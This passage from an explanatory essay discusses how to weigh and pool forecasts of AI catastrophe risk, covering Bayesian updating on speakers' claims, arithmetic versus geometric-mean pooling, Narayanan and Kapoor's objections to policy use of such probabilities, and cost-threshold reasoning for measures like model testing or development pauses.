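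If nobody has a useful record, a base rate or the current trend is a sensible starting point. Simple formulas did at least as well as experts in both the twenty-year study and the first scoring of the 2022 tournament. Tetlock adds that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. AI has recently been an exception to the short-term pattern, because tournament participants expected too little progress within three years.

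The closest record to a permanent loss of control is how often people have regained control after an automated system failed, and it supports only a very rough estimate of the likelihood.

### How much a speaker's word should count

Once a reader has a starting probability, called a prior, the speaker's statement is a new piece of evidence. Its strength depends on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5% chance. A commentator then asserts it, and the reader judges that this commentator makes such claims in 80% of the cases where they are true and 40% of those where they are false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

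$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.04}{0.42} \approx 9.5\%$$

In a thousand such cases, the claim would be true in 50, and the commentator would make it in 40 of those. It would be false in the other 950, and the commentator would make it in 380 of those. So only 40 of the 420 assertions would be true. The commentator's assertion should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 5% to about 9.5%, which means it is still probably false.

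The formula has no term for the commentator's tone, so saying "I am certain" adds weight only if this commentator says it less often when wrong. The reader should stay at 5% if the commentator would be equally likely to make the claim whether it was true or false. If the commentator made the claim in only 4% of the cases where it was false, hearing it would raise the probability to about 51%.

Confident predictions are harder to weigh when editors and social media choose whom the reader hears. Suppose 20 pundits comment on a subject, and each has an independent 20% chance of making a certain alarming claim even if it is false. The chance that at least one makes the false claim is then about 99%. A reader who sees only the most dramatic quotation learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true, even if the pundit who said it is fairly reliable.

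Hearing the same claim from several people helps only to the extent that they reached it separately. If a second, independent commentator with the same habits agrees, the probability rises from 9.5% to about 17%. Five independent commentators would bring it to about 63%, but if the other four are repeating the first, it stays at 9.5%. Asking each of them what evidence persuaded them is a good way to find out whether they are independent. For example, everyone who repeated the mistaken 23% chance of rapid AI progress was relying on a single source, the Forecasting Research Institute's report.

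What the speaker stands to gain also matters, because it affects how often they would make the claim if it were false. Suppose a company that profits from calm calls its product safe in 95% of the cases where it is safe and 90% of those where it isn't, so its reassurance is very weak evidence of safety. It calls the product unsafe in 10% of the unsafe cases but only 5% of the safe ones, so a warning from the company doubles the odds that the product is unsafe. Similarly, if a campaign group raises money by sounding the alarm, its warnings would be weak evidence of danger, and much weaker than its concession that something is safe.

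It can be hard to tell whether a forecaster gains or loses by making a prediction. When the head of an AI company warns that its models could escape control, the warning may invite regulation that the company would dislike, or it may persuade investors that the models are extraordinarily powerful. A motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. At worst, it makes the claim uninformative, which leaves the reader with the prior.

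### Pooling forecasts that are far apart

Readers who want a single number from several forecasts can average them. Averaging helped in the 2022 tournament and in Tetlock's twenty-year study, where the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of the individual foxes and the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs. Someone with one big theory can therefore be useful in a group, provided the others have different theories.

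There is more than one way to take an average, and for small probabilities the choice matters. The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 project finished with median forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Another method converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0012}{0.9988} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80}} \approx 0.0173$$

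That converts back to a probability of about 1.7%. The same two forecasts can therefore give a pooled risk of one in ten or one in sixty.

The ordinary average is right if one of the two forecasts is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in a trillion. The ordinary average is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about one in a million. Someone who thought either engineer might be right wouldn't drive across, which fits the 25% figure. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average, using the case of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust.

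A very low forecast can also dominate the geometric mean. If the sceptics had said 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. This is a serious weakness here, because how an organiser asks the question can enormously change the very small probabilities people give.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that the ordinary average has the opposite fault. It treats forecasts of 0.12% and 0.0001% as practically the same, although the second is about a thousand times lower, so the more worried forecasters in effect determine the result. Supporters also cite large comparisons on resolved questions, where the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the ordinary average.

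Another argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same answer whether the forecasts are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose both sides learn something that triples the odds of a catastrophe. The geometric mean gives about 5% either way, while the ordinary average gives 25% if the forecasts are pooled first and 22% if they are updated first. Defenders of the ordinary average don't consider this a defect. They think the evidence should also increase trust in whichever side expected it more, and that weighting both sides equally after the update leaves this out.

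The long-range study gives some support to each camp. A more elaborate method that used base rates did best for 5- and 10-year forecasts, but the ordinary average did slightly better for 25-year ones. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters have different real knowledge to combine over shorter periods, while most of their disagreement over 25 years is noise. None of these forecasts were about events as rare as an AI catastrophe.

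The choice of averaging method can determine the headline figure. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that simple averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. In the forum discussion, a reader objected that the essay was far too confident in the geometric mean, and the reply conceded that there was a reasonable case for simple averages too.

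Neither method is clearly right for the 2023 forecasts. The two sides start from assumptions that can't both be true, which favours the ordinary average. But each forecaster had presumably already allowed for being wrong, which makes it less natural to treat one forecast as simply correct. Reporting 0.12% and 20% separately is more informative than giving either pooled figure alone.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

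In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to any use of such probabilities in policy, though not to forecasting as research. They start from the premise that a government must justify its restrictions to the people who bear the burden. If it wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, they argue that an expert's estimate of a 10% risk is not a justification.

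They see only a few ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nobody can count past cases of human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such theory connects today's AI to a future loss of control. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but that this estimate would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

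That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can show whose judgement is good. A good record on elections would not convince them of a forecaster's prediction that aliens are about to land. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster can score well while habitually exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. A grader would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score.

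This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck with the questions would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the other assumptions unchanged. A grader who looked only at rare events would need fewer still. If 1% were the right probability for each of 300 independent events, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened, so a forecaster who gave 1% to each and saw none happen would probably have exaggerated. Exaggeration is therefore difficult but possible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about aliens still holds, though, because a forecaster who is well calibrated about rare storms or coups may not be well calibrated about AI.

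They suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change everything are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to state the higher number. They set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

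In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues that stated probabilities complement scenarios and written analysis, and that they make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Tetlock and colleagues argue, about long-range forecasts more generally, that anyone who gives good forecasters no weight would have to be certain that those forecasters' past success doesn't predict their future success. They add that people who are that certain tend to forecast badly.

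A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty about the risk also weakens the essay's own claims. The essay says that nobody can estimate the risk, yet it confidently claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase it. It recommends policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought that governments should also check that their policies would do good if the risk is high.

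The first scoring of the 2022 tournament also weakened one of their side arguments. They wrote that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer superforecasters' forecasts to AI experts', because domain experts usually forecast worse. In that scoring, superforecasters were no more accurate than domain experts, least of all on AI.

The main objection still holds in a narrower form, which is that a government shouldn't treat an estimate of 3% or 10% as a measurement, or base a costly law on it alone. But the government can't avoid judging how likely the danger is, because doing nothing also depends on an assumption about the risk. If it states that assumption as a range and gives its reasons, others can at least challenge it.

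### When the number changes the decision

A researcher whom Gary Marcus had quoted on the subject suggested, in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, that analysts should first work out how probable a catastrophe would have to be for a particular measure against it to be worthwhile. People care about the probability because it bears on how much they should give up to reduce it.

If a catastrophe would cost *L*, and a measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk, the measure is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is above *C*/(*rL*). Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and each measure would remove a tenth of the risk.

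| Measure | Cost | Worth it above | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of powerful models | $1 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| A pause in developing the most capable models | $500 billion | 5% | No | Yes |
| A pause that disrupts the whole economy | $5 trillion | 50% | No | No |

People who say 1% and people who say 25% should agree about the testing, which even the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% would justify, and about the most expensive pause. They should disagree only about the cheaper pause. Whether a pooled forecast justifies that pause would depend on the pooling method, since one method gives 10%, which is above the threshold, and another gives 1.7%, which is below it.

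Even then, whether the pause would reduce the risk may matter more than the probability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make AI more dangerous, the pause would do harm, and the higher the risk, the more harm it would do. Two people who both put the risk at 25% could therefore want opposite policies. Another reader of their essay pointed out that people who publish forecasts seldom say which precautions they assume. To judge a measure, a government needs estimates of the risk with it and without it. A single forecast that already allows for efforts to prevent the catastrophe provides neither.

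If someone counts all the people who might ever live as part of the loss, *L* becomes so large that almost any measure is worthwhile at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. A person who reasons this way would again take the same action at 1% as at 25%, but also at one in a billion, and would have to reject any measure with a tiny chance of making extinction more likely.

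Some preparations are useful over a wide range of probabilities. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the Harvard Kennedy School conference that disaster managers should assume bad things will happen and judge themselves by how much harm they avoid. For AI, that could mean practising shutdowns and keeping essential services able to run without the models. But these preparations cost money, and Gardner and Tetlock point out that nobody can decide how strong to make a skyscraper without some idea of how likely an earthquake is. They recommend small steps that people can test before going further. A government unsure about a pause could fund tests now and announce in advance which results would lead it to impose one.
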